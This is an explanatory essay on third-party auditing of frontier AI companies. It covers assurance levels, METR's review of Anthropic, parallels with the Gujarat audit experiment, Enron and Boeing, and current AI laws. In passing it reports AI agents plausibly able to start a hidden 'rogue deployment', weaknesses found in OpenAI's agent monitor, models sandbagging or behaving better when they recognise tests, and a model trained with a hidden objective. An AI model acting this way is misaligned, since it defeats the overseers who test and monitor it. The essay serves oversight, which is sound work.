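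### An audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor had come to check the bioweapon filters in the autumn of 2025. Under the process that Brundage and colleagues recommend, the work might have gone like this:

1. The auditor sets the criteria, which say what counts as passing. Here, the filters must run on every conversation with a model that needs them.
2. The auditor and the company agree on the scope. If it covers only the public product, the contractors' chats fall outside it and the auditor finds nothing wrong.
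3. The company gives access to the models with and without filters, the design documents, the logs and the staff.
4. The auditor tries to get past the filters, then compares the log of conversations with the log of filter decisions. Any conversation without a matching decision needs an explanation, so the auditor asks the engineers.
5. The auditor drafts the findings: how many chats the filters missed, for how long, why, and how much harm could have resulted.
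6. Management responds. It can correct mistakes and supply missing evidence, and the auditor records any objections that remain.
7. The board receives the full report, including the confidential parts.
8. The auditor or the company publishes a shorter version with the scope, the conclusions, the reasoning and the level of confidence.

A company can avoid bad news most easily by limiting what the audit covers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to widen the scope during the audit, and to list in the report everything they left out and why. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the missing evidence is unfavourable, as financial auditors sometimes do.

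The auditor also needs to keep the tests from the company's engineers, who might otherwise train the model to pass them, perhaps without meaning to. Writing down the tests and the pass marks before seeing any results can make a bad result harder to explain away.

A founder who is also chief executive sees the draft findings before the board does, which is another reason to let the auditor speak directly to the board's committee.

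### What each level of access can reveal

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An auditor at a higher level sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can detect | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with its filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; obvious gaps in the paperwork | Other models; abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
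| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Key systems in more depth, samples of logs, computing records, decision records, staff from several teams | Carelessness; rules that staff don't follow; selective use of favourable results | Secret training runs; faults outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
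| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Even fairly small hidden training runs; selective disclosure | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already work at AAL-1 and would be ready for AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

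The lower levels are weak against a hidden model because they rely on sampling. Suppose a company has 40 versions of its models, one of which is dangerous. An auditor who examines eight, chosen at random from a complete list, has a one in five chance of examining the dangerous one. If the company leaves that version off the list, the chance is zero, however many of the other 39 the auditor checks.

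An auditor can look for a model that isn't on the list by using compute accounting, which compares the computing the company's chips could have done with the jobs in its records. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the records account for 97% of them, the missing 3% could be harmless bookkeeping errors or 3,000 chips working on a secret model all month. The accounts would have to include rented chips. Even then, someone could remove an existing model's safeguards with a brief training run, which needs so little computing that only AAL-4 is meant to catch it.

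Hidden models matter because a developer can use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that the company had no plans to ship. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. An outsider with access only to released products could not have reached that conclusion. But METR presumably had to trust each company to identify its most capable models.

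Auditors can also be misled when nobody is hiding anything. They may examine the flagship product while a riskier version runs elsewhere in the company. They may approve a model after testing it in a chat window, and the next week the company connects it to new tools. They may find good security around the public service and overlook weak security around the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to study the whole company and their conclusions to expire when something important changes.

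At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they might catch a careless founder but probably not a dishonest one, unless an employee speaks up. That is a good reason to give staff a protected way to contact the auditor, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, and perhaps a reward for revealing hidden work.

### The company's own auditors

External auditors are at a company only temporarily, so they rely partly on its permanent staff. Internal audit is a team inside the company that tests its controls and reports to the board as well as management. The profession dates from the 1930s, and such teams are now standard at listed companies and banks. In 2023, Jonas Schuett proposed that frontier AI developers should have them too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the practical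 choices.

The head of the team, usually with the title of chief audit executive, ranks the company's risks and proposes a plan for the coming months, which the board approves. The team can then examine risks in three places:

- In the model, auditors ask whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect what it can really do. This is the most direct evidence, but it goes out of date fastest, costs the most and can hold up a release.
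- In the systems around the model, they check who can copy the weights, whether monitoring notices misuse, and how staff respond to an incident. Ordinary security auditors already have many of the skills for this.
- In the company's governance, they check who can approve a release, who can override a safety rule and whether warnings reach the board. These checks are the cheapest and stay valid the longest.

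A company can employ these auditors itself or hire an outside firm. Its own staff are less likely to leak information but may find it harder to be independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a permanent chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. The company can then limit each person's access to what the work requires, or let specialists study sensitive material in a secure room where they can't copy it.

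An internal team can save an external auditor a lot of time by handing over its list of systems, its test records and any unresolved faults. The auditor should still repeat some of the tests to see whether the internal work is reliable. Anthropic shared internal work in a similar way when it assessed the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it provided redacted and unredacted drafts of its assessment, along with an internal team's draft review.

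The board benefits from hearing from both the internal team and the external auditor. If the internal team reports that a fault is fixed and the external auditor finds it is still there, the directors learn that the fault remains and that they should trust the internal team less. The Accord requires both kinds of review. The European Union's code of practice is more flexible. Companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing their risk controls and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

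Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to reassure the public by itself. According to Gomez and colleagues, Schuett had already warned that real independence would be hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Internal auditors can bypass the chief executive and report to the board, but at a founder-controlled company the board members owe their seats to the chief executive.

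### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how much an invited reviewer can learn. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, a developer's AI capabilities could grow faster than its safety work, and outsiders might not notice until it released a new model.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people would. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also read the private version of the August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described the arrangement as "employee-like access".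 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices.

To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It compared two growth rates:

speed-up = (growth per year since October 2025) / (growth per year from March 2024 to October 2025).

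The main estimate was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast in the past year as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

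The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure, and METR was unsure how closely it matched real-world progress. News reports left out much of this caution. AP (2026) summed up the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

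The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that could help its rivals move faster. METR could still publish a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe. Bot Mutiny listed these kinds as key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

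Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a rival could use the redacted details to speed up its research. But a company could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing evidence, and readers couldn't tell whether it was doing so. They have to trust METR, which wrote that the public was relying on its judgment more than would be ideal.

### What METR found in the private risk report

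Access to the private risk report led to METR's sharpest criticism. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

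Anthropic's public statement was true if its central estimate was right, but it was misleading because nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and the company left out its own doubts. According to Brinsa, METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

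METR had no power to compel any of this, and midway through the work Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic has published its own figures on this subject in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but no outside evaluator has verified them yet. The company says in the same paper that it plans to have outside evaluators verify such numbers.

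METR did have the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on them. A lighter METR review that October had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions to that review. But a company with a veto can block a critical review without the public learning that it existed, whereas readers can at least ask about a redaction they can see.

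Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR access and letting it publish an unflattering comparison. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Trustees and directors now have an outside opinion that one of the company's public statements about risk was too reassuring. They can ask management to explain the statement, and they have more reason to read the next report carefully.

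Outside reviewers can also find faults that companies then fix. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found several. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its live systems, although METR had not verified the patches. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. All of this depended on the companies' willingness to listen, so a reviewer who can only persuade would be much less useful against a founder who had already decided to go ahead.

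### Models that recognise a test

Even a company that shares everything can't guarantee a reliable audit, because the model may behave differently when tested. If it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), it may behave better than usual. It may also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities (sandbagging), and so seem less capable than it is.

The effect on an auditor's confidence can be large. Suppose an auditor runs *n* realistic tests and sees no misbehaviour. If the model acts the same way in tests as in real use, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 3/*n* of cases. Now suppose the model recognises a fraction *d* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other *n*(1 − *d*) tests tell the auditor anything, so the limit rises to about

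3 / (*n*(1 − *d*)).

With 1,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.3% if the model never recognises a test and 3% if it recognises nine in ten. The auditor doesn't know how often the model recognises tests, and this is hard to estimate if the model conceals it.

Auditors can make tests more realistic, study the model's internal workings or look at records of how it behaves in ordinary use. In March 2026, such records helped METR review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An auditor advising a board before a release doesn't have that evidence.

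### Fast releases and few auditors

AI developers change their products faster than auditors can examine them. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of about 110 days between major model releases. The August risk report described Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, and METR published its review of the section on automated research 113 days later, on 5 November. In that time a company could have released another model, so its directors would have had a review of the older one.

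Companies can partly solve this by auditing some things more often than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep review of the company's governance and security once or twice a year, a shorter review before each major release or after a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily. Such monitoring would also have been the best way to catch the missing bioweapon filters, because a program can compare two logs every hour.

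People with the right skills are harder to find than money. Even the most expensive audits in the table would cost a leading developer very little, and METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But an auditor needs to understand AI training, security and corporate governance, and sometimes biology. Many people with this knowledge work for the developers or own shares in them. One member of the METR team at Anthropic had discussed a job there and received an offer, which they declined. A colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

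Brundage and colleagues suggest combining specialists from several organisations under one lead auditor. Anthropic has begun to use more than one evaluator, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. But a larger group creates more ways for secrets to leak. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

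### What counts as safe enough?

AI auditors have no equivalent of the detailed, profession-wide rules that financial auditors use to check a company's accounts. They can check whether a developer followed its own safety policy, but a weak policy is easier to follow than a strict one.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the current enthusiasm for auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but they may have trained their models to do well on those tests. Their public claims about the danger are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute.

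Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could help write the standards, and readers could judge the investigators' work. The redactions at Anthropic show how hard it will be to publish this evidence, since what is most useful to scientists may also be the most useful to rivals.

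Until better standards exist, auditors will probably get clearer answers about specific thresholds than about safety in general. METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed low risk, but that was a judgment about an uncertain future. On the narrower question of whether the models had crossed the early warning threshold, METR could compare Anthropic's public wording with its private figures. A board that wants useful audits should therefore insist on precise thresholds before a model is ready for release, when management has less reason to argue about where to set them.

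## Does an audit work when the company chooses and pays the auditor?

In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the Accord lets AI developers do the same. A company that dislikes an auditor's report can hire someone else the next year, which may discourage the auditor from reporting faults. The best evidence on how much this arrangement distorts audits and how to fix it comes from factories in western India.

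### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state's pollution regulator. On paper, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that lied, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

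Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the safeguards weren't working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. With fees that low, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

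The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 233 of them moved to a new system, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
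3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants audited under the old system and found that the auditors had often understated it. For particulates, an air pollutant, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with a fifth of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

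Under the new system that figure fell to about 5%, a drop of roughly 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so better auditors can't explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the comparison group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28%. This result is less solid than the one on honesty. The drop came mostly from water pollution, and a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell by almost half.

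The dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over, it threatened closure or cut off the power in less than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when a plant was more than ten times over. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where a plant had reason to fear the regulator's response.

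### Which part did the work?

The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay made a difference. There is also tentative evidence that the re-checks helped. Late in the second year, audit firms that had recently had a reading re-measured became more accurate at plants under the old system too, perhaps because they realised that somebody might check those as well.

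Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no re-checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. Re-checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still wins customers. Random assignment alone fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements. A company that copied only one part of the reform shouldn't expect an 80% fall in false reports.

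Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in 2012 and put them into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a group that funds evaluations of development programmes. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't send a friendly auditor to a particular plant. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the people re-checking the audits might eventually collude with the auditors.

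### Would it transfer to AI?

The conflict of interest is the same, but the experiment had hundreds of plants and between 34 and 42 audit firms a year, whereas the Accord has six companies and only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model.

Small numbers weaken random re-checks. Suppose an auditor in Gujarat invented readings at ten plants, and each had an independent 20% chance of a re-check. The chance that at least one came under scrutiny was

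1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

An AI auditor who writes one misleading report a year would face a 20% chance of having it re-checked. To deter that auditor as well as one who writes many misleading reports, a second team would have to re-check nearly every report. That is affordable with six companies, but it would take up the time of scarce experts.

Random assignments would also need to last longer than a year, because a new auditor takes months to understand a developer's systems and a yearly lottery would waste much of that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods when a business is complicated. An AI developer's auditor could, for example, serve a fixed three-year term that the developer couldn't end early or extend.

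Accuracy is harder to reward in AI audits because nobody can measure the true probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. The colleges, by contrast, could measure the same chimney with the same instruments within days. A second team auditing an AI developer can repeat some tests and check the logs, as with the missing bioweapon filters at Anthropic, but it can't easily score a judgment that the overall risk is "very low".

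Auditors of AI are easier to test than auditors of chimneys, because an examiner can plant a fault in a model and see whether they find it. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what it was. Three teams did, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. A body that assigned auditors could run such trials regularly and give less work to those who kept missing planted faults.

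Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in a concentrated market, but they add that recent American history suggests it isn't enough. This is a reason to doubt the more optimistic view that, in a small market, a few well-known auditors will protect their reputations without these safeguards.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Early in 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether Enron's accounting made the company too risky to keep as a client. They noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep the client. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

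Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed. Andersen had as much reputation to lose as any auditor, and it still gave way to an important client.

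Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of independent directors, rather than management, must now hire and oversee a listed company's auditor. The auditor may not sell most kinds of consulting to the same client, and the partner in charge must change every five years. The act also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years, and can fine or ban firms.

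Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to force companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

Inspection seems to help. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies according to whether their governments let American inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its controls. But in 46% of the audits the inspectors examined in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

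### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft design it certifies, so it lets some employees of aircraft makers approve work on its behalf. Those at Boeing were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid and managed them.

The arrangement failed with the 737 MAX, whose two crashes led to the shareholder suit against Boeing's directors. Late in development, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software more powerful, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who represented the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. Congressional investigators published the result in 2020, after the crashes. Congress then gave the FAA more say over which employees could represent it and banned companies from interfering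 with those employees' work.

The FAA's reason for relying on Boeing applies to AI too, because the people who understand a frontier model best mostly work for its developer. The Accord's internal teams will be in a similar position to the Boeing employees. But a Boeing engineer who resisted pressure could appeal to a regulator that could keep the aircraft on the ground, and the Accord provides nobody with comparable power.

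### What the Accord leaves to the companies

The Accord requires an independent external auditor or evaluator but does not define "independent". Avani Desai made this criticism in November 2026, and pointed out that the Accord does not specify who is qualified to be an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and a firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then give a favourable opinion of them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work.

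Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the auditors' work. These are sensible, but Gujarat's auditors were already qualified and certified before the experiment, and they falsely reported compliance in nearly a third of their readings. Of her proposals, the independent checks come closest to what worked there, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor.

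The White House timetable makes the problem slightly worse, because each company is due to hire its auditor a month before the target date for its board committee to meet. Unless the directors act early, management will probably pick the auditor. Sarbanes–Oxley took this choice away from management for financial audits.

As of early December, no signatory is publicly known to have named its auditor for the Accord. Anthropic hasn't said whether METR or any of its other evaluators will fill the role. METR has traditionally relied on donations and not charged developers for its evaluations, but it still needs the developer to invite it back.

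The Accord also has no rule about dismissing an auditor. A listed company that changes its accountants must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the former accountants. If the six companies promised to do the same for AI auditors, a founder could still dismiss one who disagreed with the company, but investors, employees and officials would find out.

### A standards body run by the developers

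Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could decide who counts as an auditor. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on the body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

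Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan an authority that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that the companies had not set out its enforcement powers. The plan is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry, and federal law requires most brokerages to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves its rules. Without that legal backing, a developer could leave the new authority if it disliked a decision.

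The three companies originally wanted a body with federal oversight. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, the White House had drafted an order for one, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. The administration then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

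According to the same summary, Meta and many developers of open models will probably not be in the first round of assessments. An outside check is especially useful at a founder-controlled company like Meta. Some people in the industry worry instead that the largest developers will write standards that keep smaller rivals out.

The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, although the companies had not yet approached everyone on their list. Both are well qualified, but both would have a conflict of interest, because METR would be an obvious applicant for certification and OpenAI would be one of the companies assessed. The field is so small that experts without a conflict are hard to find.

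Certification could still be useful if the authority also assigned the auditors and collected their fees from all its members, as the central pool did in Gujarat. The published plans don't include this.

### Who can act on a bad finding?

Suppose an auditor reports that a model's safeguards don't work, but the founder wants to release it anyway. The board can act fastest, since it can order a halt the same day. But it is also the body a controlling founder can most easily overrule, for the reasons given in earlier sections.

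US law can require financial auditors to report a client to its regulator. Under a 1995 law, an accountant who finds a serious illegal act at a listed company must tell the board if management doesn't deal with it. If the board also fails to act, the accountant makes a formal report to the directors, and the company has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the accountant must tell the commission directly. At a founder-controlled AI developer, a similar rule would matter more than almost any improvement in testing, because the founder could no longer keep an auditor's finding inside the company.

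Someone outside would then need the power to do something about it:

- **A regulator** can be the strongest check if companies need its permission in advance, as aircraft makers do from the FAA. The company then has to prove its case before it can sell anything. No American regulator has this power over AI models. The federal government's testing centre can examine models but not block them, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.
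- **An attorney general** can sue on the public's behalf and demand documents. This takes months or years, and the office has to learn of the problem first. A company that publicly said it had passed its audit when it hadn't might break existing laws against deceiving consumers or investors.
- **A court** can issue an emergency order within days. Somebody with a right to sue has to ask for it and show that serious harm is likely, which is difficult when the audit is confidential. After an accident the finding would be powerful evidence that the company knew of the danger.
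- **An insurer** can raise the price of cover or refuse it. Unlike the others, it loses money directly if it believes an audit that is too generous, so it has a good reason to check. But a very rich company can go without insurance, and a policy that pays out at most $1 billion gives the insurer no financial reason to distinguish between a $1 billion accident and a $20 trillion one.

Facebook's outside assessor came closest to combining these roles. Its findings went to a regulator that could go to court, although the resulting case took years. If a model is due out on Friday, only the board, a court willing to issue an emergency order, or a regulator whose approval is required could act in time.

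### What the law required in December 2026

The main laws on frontier AI rely on disclosure more than on audits:

| | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | Yes, by an auditor the company hires | None | None outside the company |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No, but developers must disclose how they use outside assessors | $1 million per violation | No approval needed before release |
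| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No approval needed before release |
| EU AI Act, with fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Not in the act itself; its code of practice usually expects outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
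| State-licensed private verifiers (proposal) | Yes, for developers that opt in | Loss of certification | None |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. An earlier version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. New York's law is similar. Because both laws make companies publish their safety rules, an auditor could check whether a company followed them, but neither law requires the company to hire one.

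The American penalties are small enough for a large developer to ignore. A company with $36.5 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in about 14 minutes and $3 million in about 43. The European maximum of 3% equals about 11 days of revenue. A fine that large could change a decision, but only if the company expects the Commission to find the violation and impose close to the maximum.

The Commission also has the only explicit power in the table to take a dangerous model off the market, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. But it has to establish a serious risk and follow a formal procedure, so it is more likely to withdraw a model after release than to prevent its release. It can't control what a company does with an unreleased model in California. The code of practice is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

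California's SB 813, in its original form, proposed a different system, in which the attorney general could license private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. Supporters hoped that specialists could update their standards faster than a legislature. The bill stalled in committee in 2025, and the idea was still mostly a proposal at the end of 2026.

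This design is weak because developers could choose among the verifiers. Each verifier would earn more by being lenient, much like the licensed auditors in Gujarat, and a developer that passed would gain protection against claims by people its model harmed. The attorney general could withdraw a bad verifier's licence, but Gujarat's regulator had the same power and it didn't prevent lenient audits. Assigning verifiers at random would fix much of this problem.

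In June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, published a discussion draft of a federal law that would go further than California's or New York's. According to the accounting firm EY, the draft would require outside audits of frontier developers and protect whistleblowers.

### Cost, secrecy and delay

Of developers' three main complaints about compulsory audits, cost is the weakest for the largest companies, which could pay for even a continuous audit out of a few hours' revenue. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, though they called these numbers far from definitive. A small developer would find a million-dollar audit much harder to afford, so California and New York reserve their strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But a cheap model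 from a small company could still be dangerous, so it would be better to set duties by what a model can do, if regulators could make that work.

Protecting the company's secrets is a more serious problem, and random assignment makes it worse because the company would have to open its systems to auditors it did not choose. METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that the worry is reasonable. The company could have the right to reject an auditor who works for a rival or fails a security check, as long as it had to give its reasons and couldn't keep rejecting auditors until it got a friendly one. Auditors could also do the most sensitive work on the company's own computers. Accountants have handled the secrets of competing companies for decades, although stolen accounts are less dangerous than a stolen model.

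An outside body could also make secrecy less suspicious. If an official could read the full and redacted versions of a report, such as METR's on Anthropic, someone other than the company and its chosen reviewer could tell the public whether the redactions were justified.

How much an audit delays releases depends on how it is done. A developer that releases a major model about every 110 days makes about 3.3 releases a year, and adding a separate two-week review to each would reduce that to 2.9. The reduction would usually be smaller in practice, because auditors can examine security and governance while the model is still in training. A long delay should happen mainly when auditors find something wrong.

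Even a short delay has drawbacks, since a new model might help doctors or fix security holes in other software. The delay could also help a rival that faces no audit. Applying the same rule to every large American developer would remove that advantage among them, but a developer abroad would still have it. European law partly addresses this problem because it applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever the company is based. It doesn't cover a foreign developer that keeps its best model for its own use, and an audit rule that slowed only the more careful companies could leave that developer further ahead.

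## Who oversees the overseers?

Most of the remedies in earlier sections add an overseer. A founder might make a dangerous decision, so the company has a board. The founder elects the board, so a trust appoints some of the directors instead. Directors know too little about the models, so an auditor examines the models. In Gujarat, a second team re-measured what the auditors had reported. It is fair to ask who checks the second team.

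This is the regress of oversight. Written out as an argument, it has three premises:

1. Anyone with unchecked power needs an overseer.
2. An overseer strong enough to matter also has power, and can be lazy, mistaken or corrupt.
3. Nobody can be their own overseer.

It follows that every overseer needs another one, without end. Since the supply of people is limited, a real chain must either stop at someone nobody checks or loop back, so that the last overseer answers to someone earlier in the chain.

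### From Juvenal to Hurwicz

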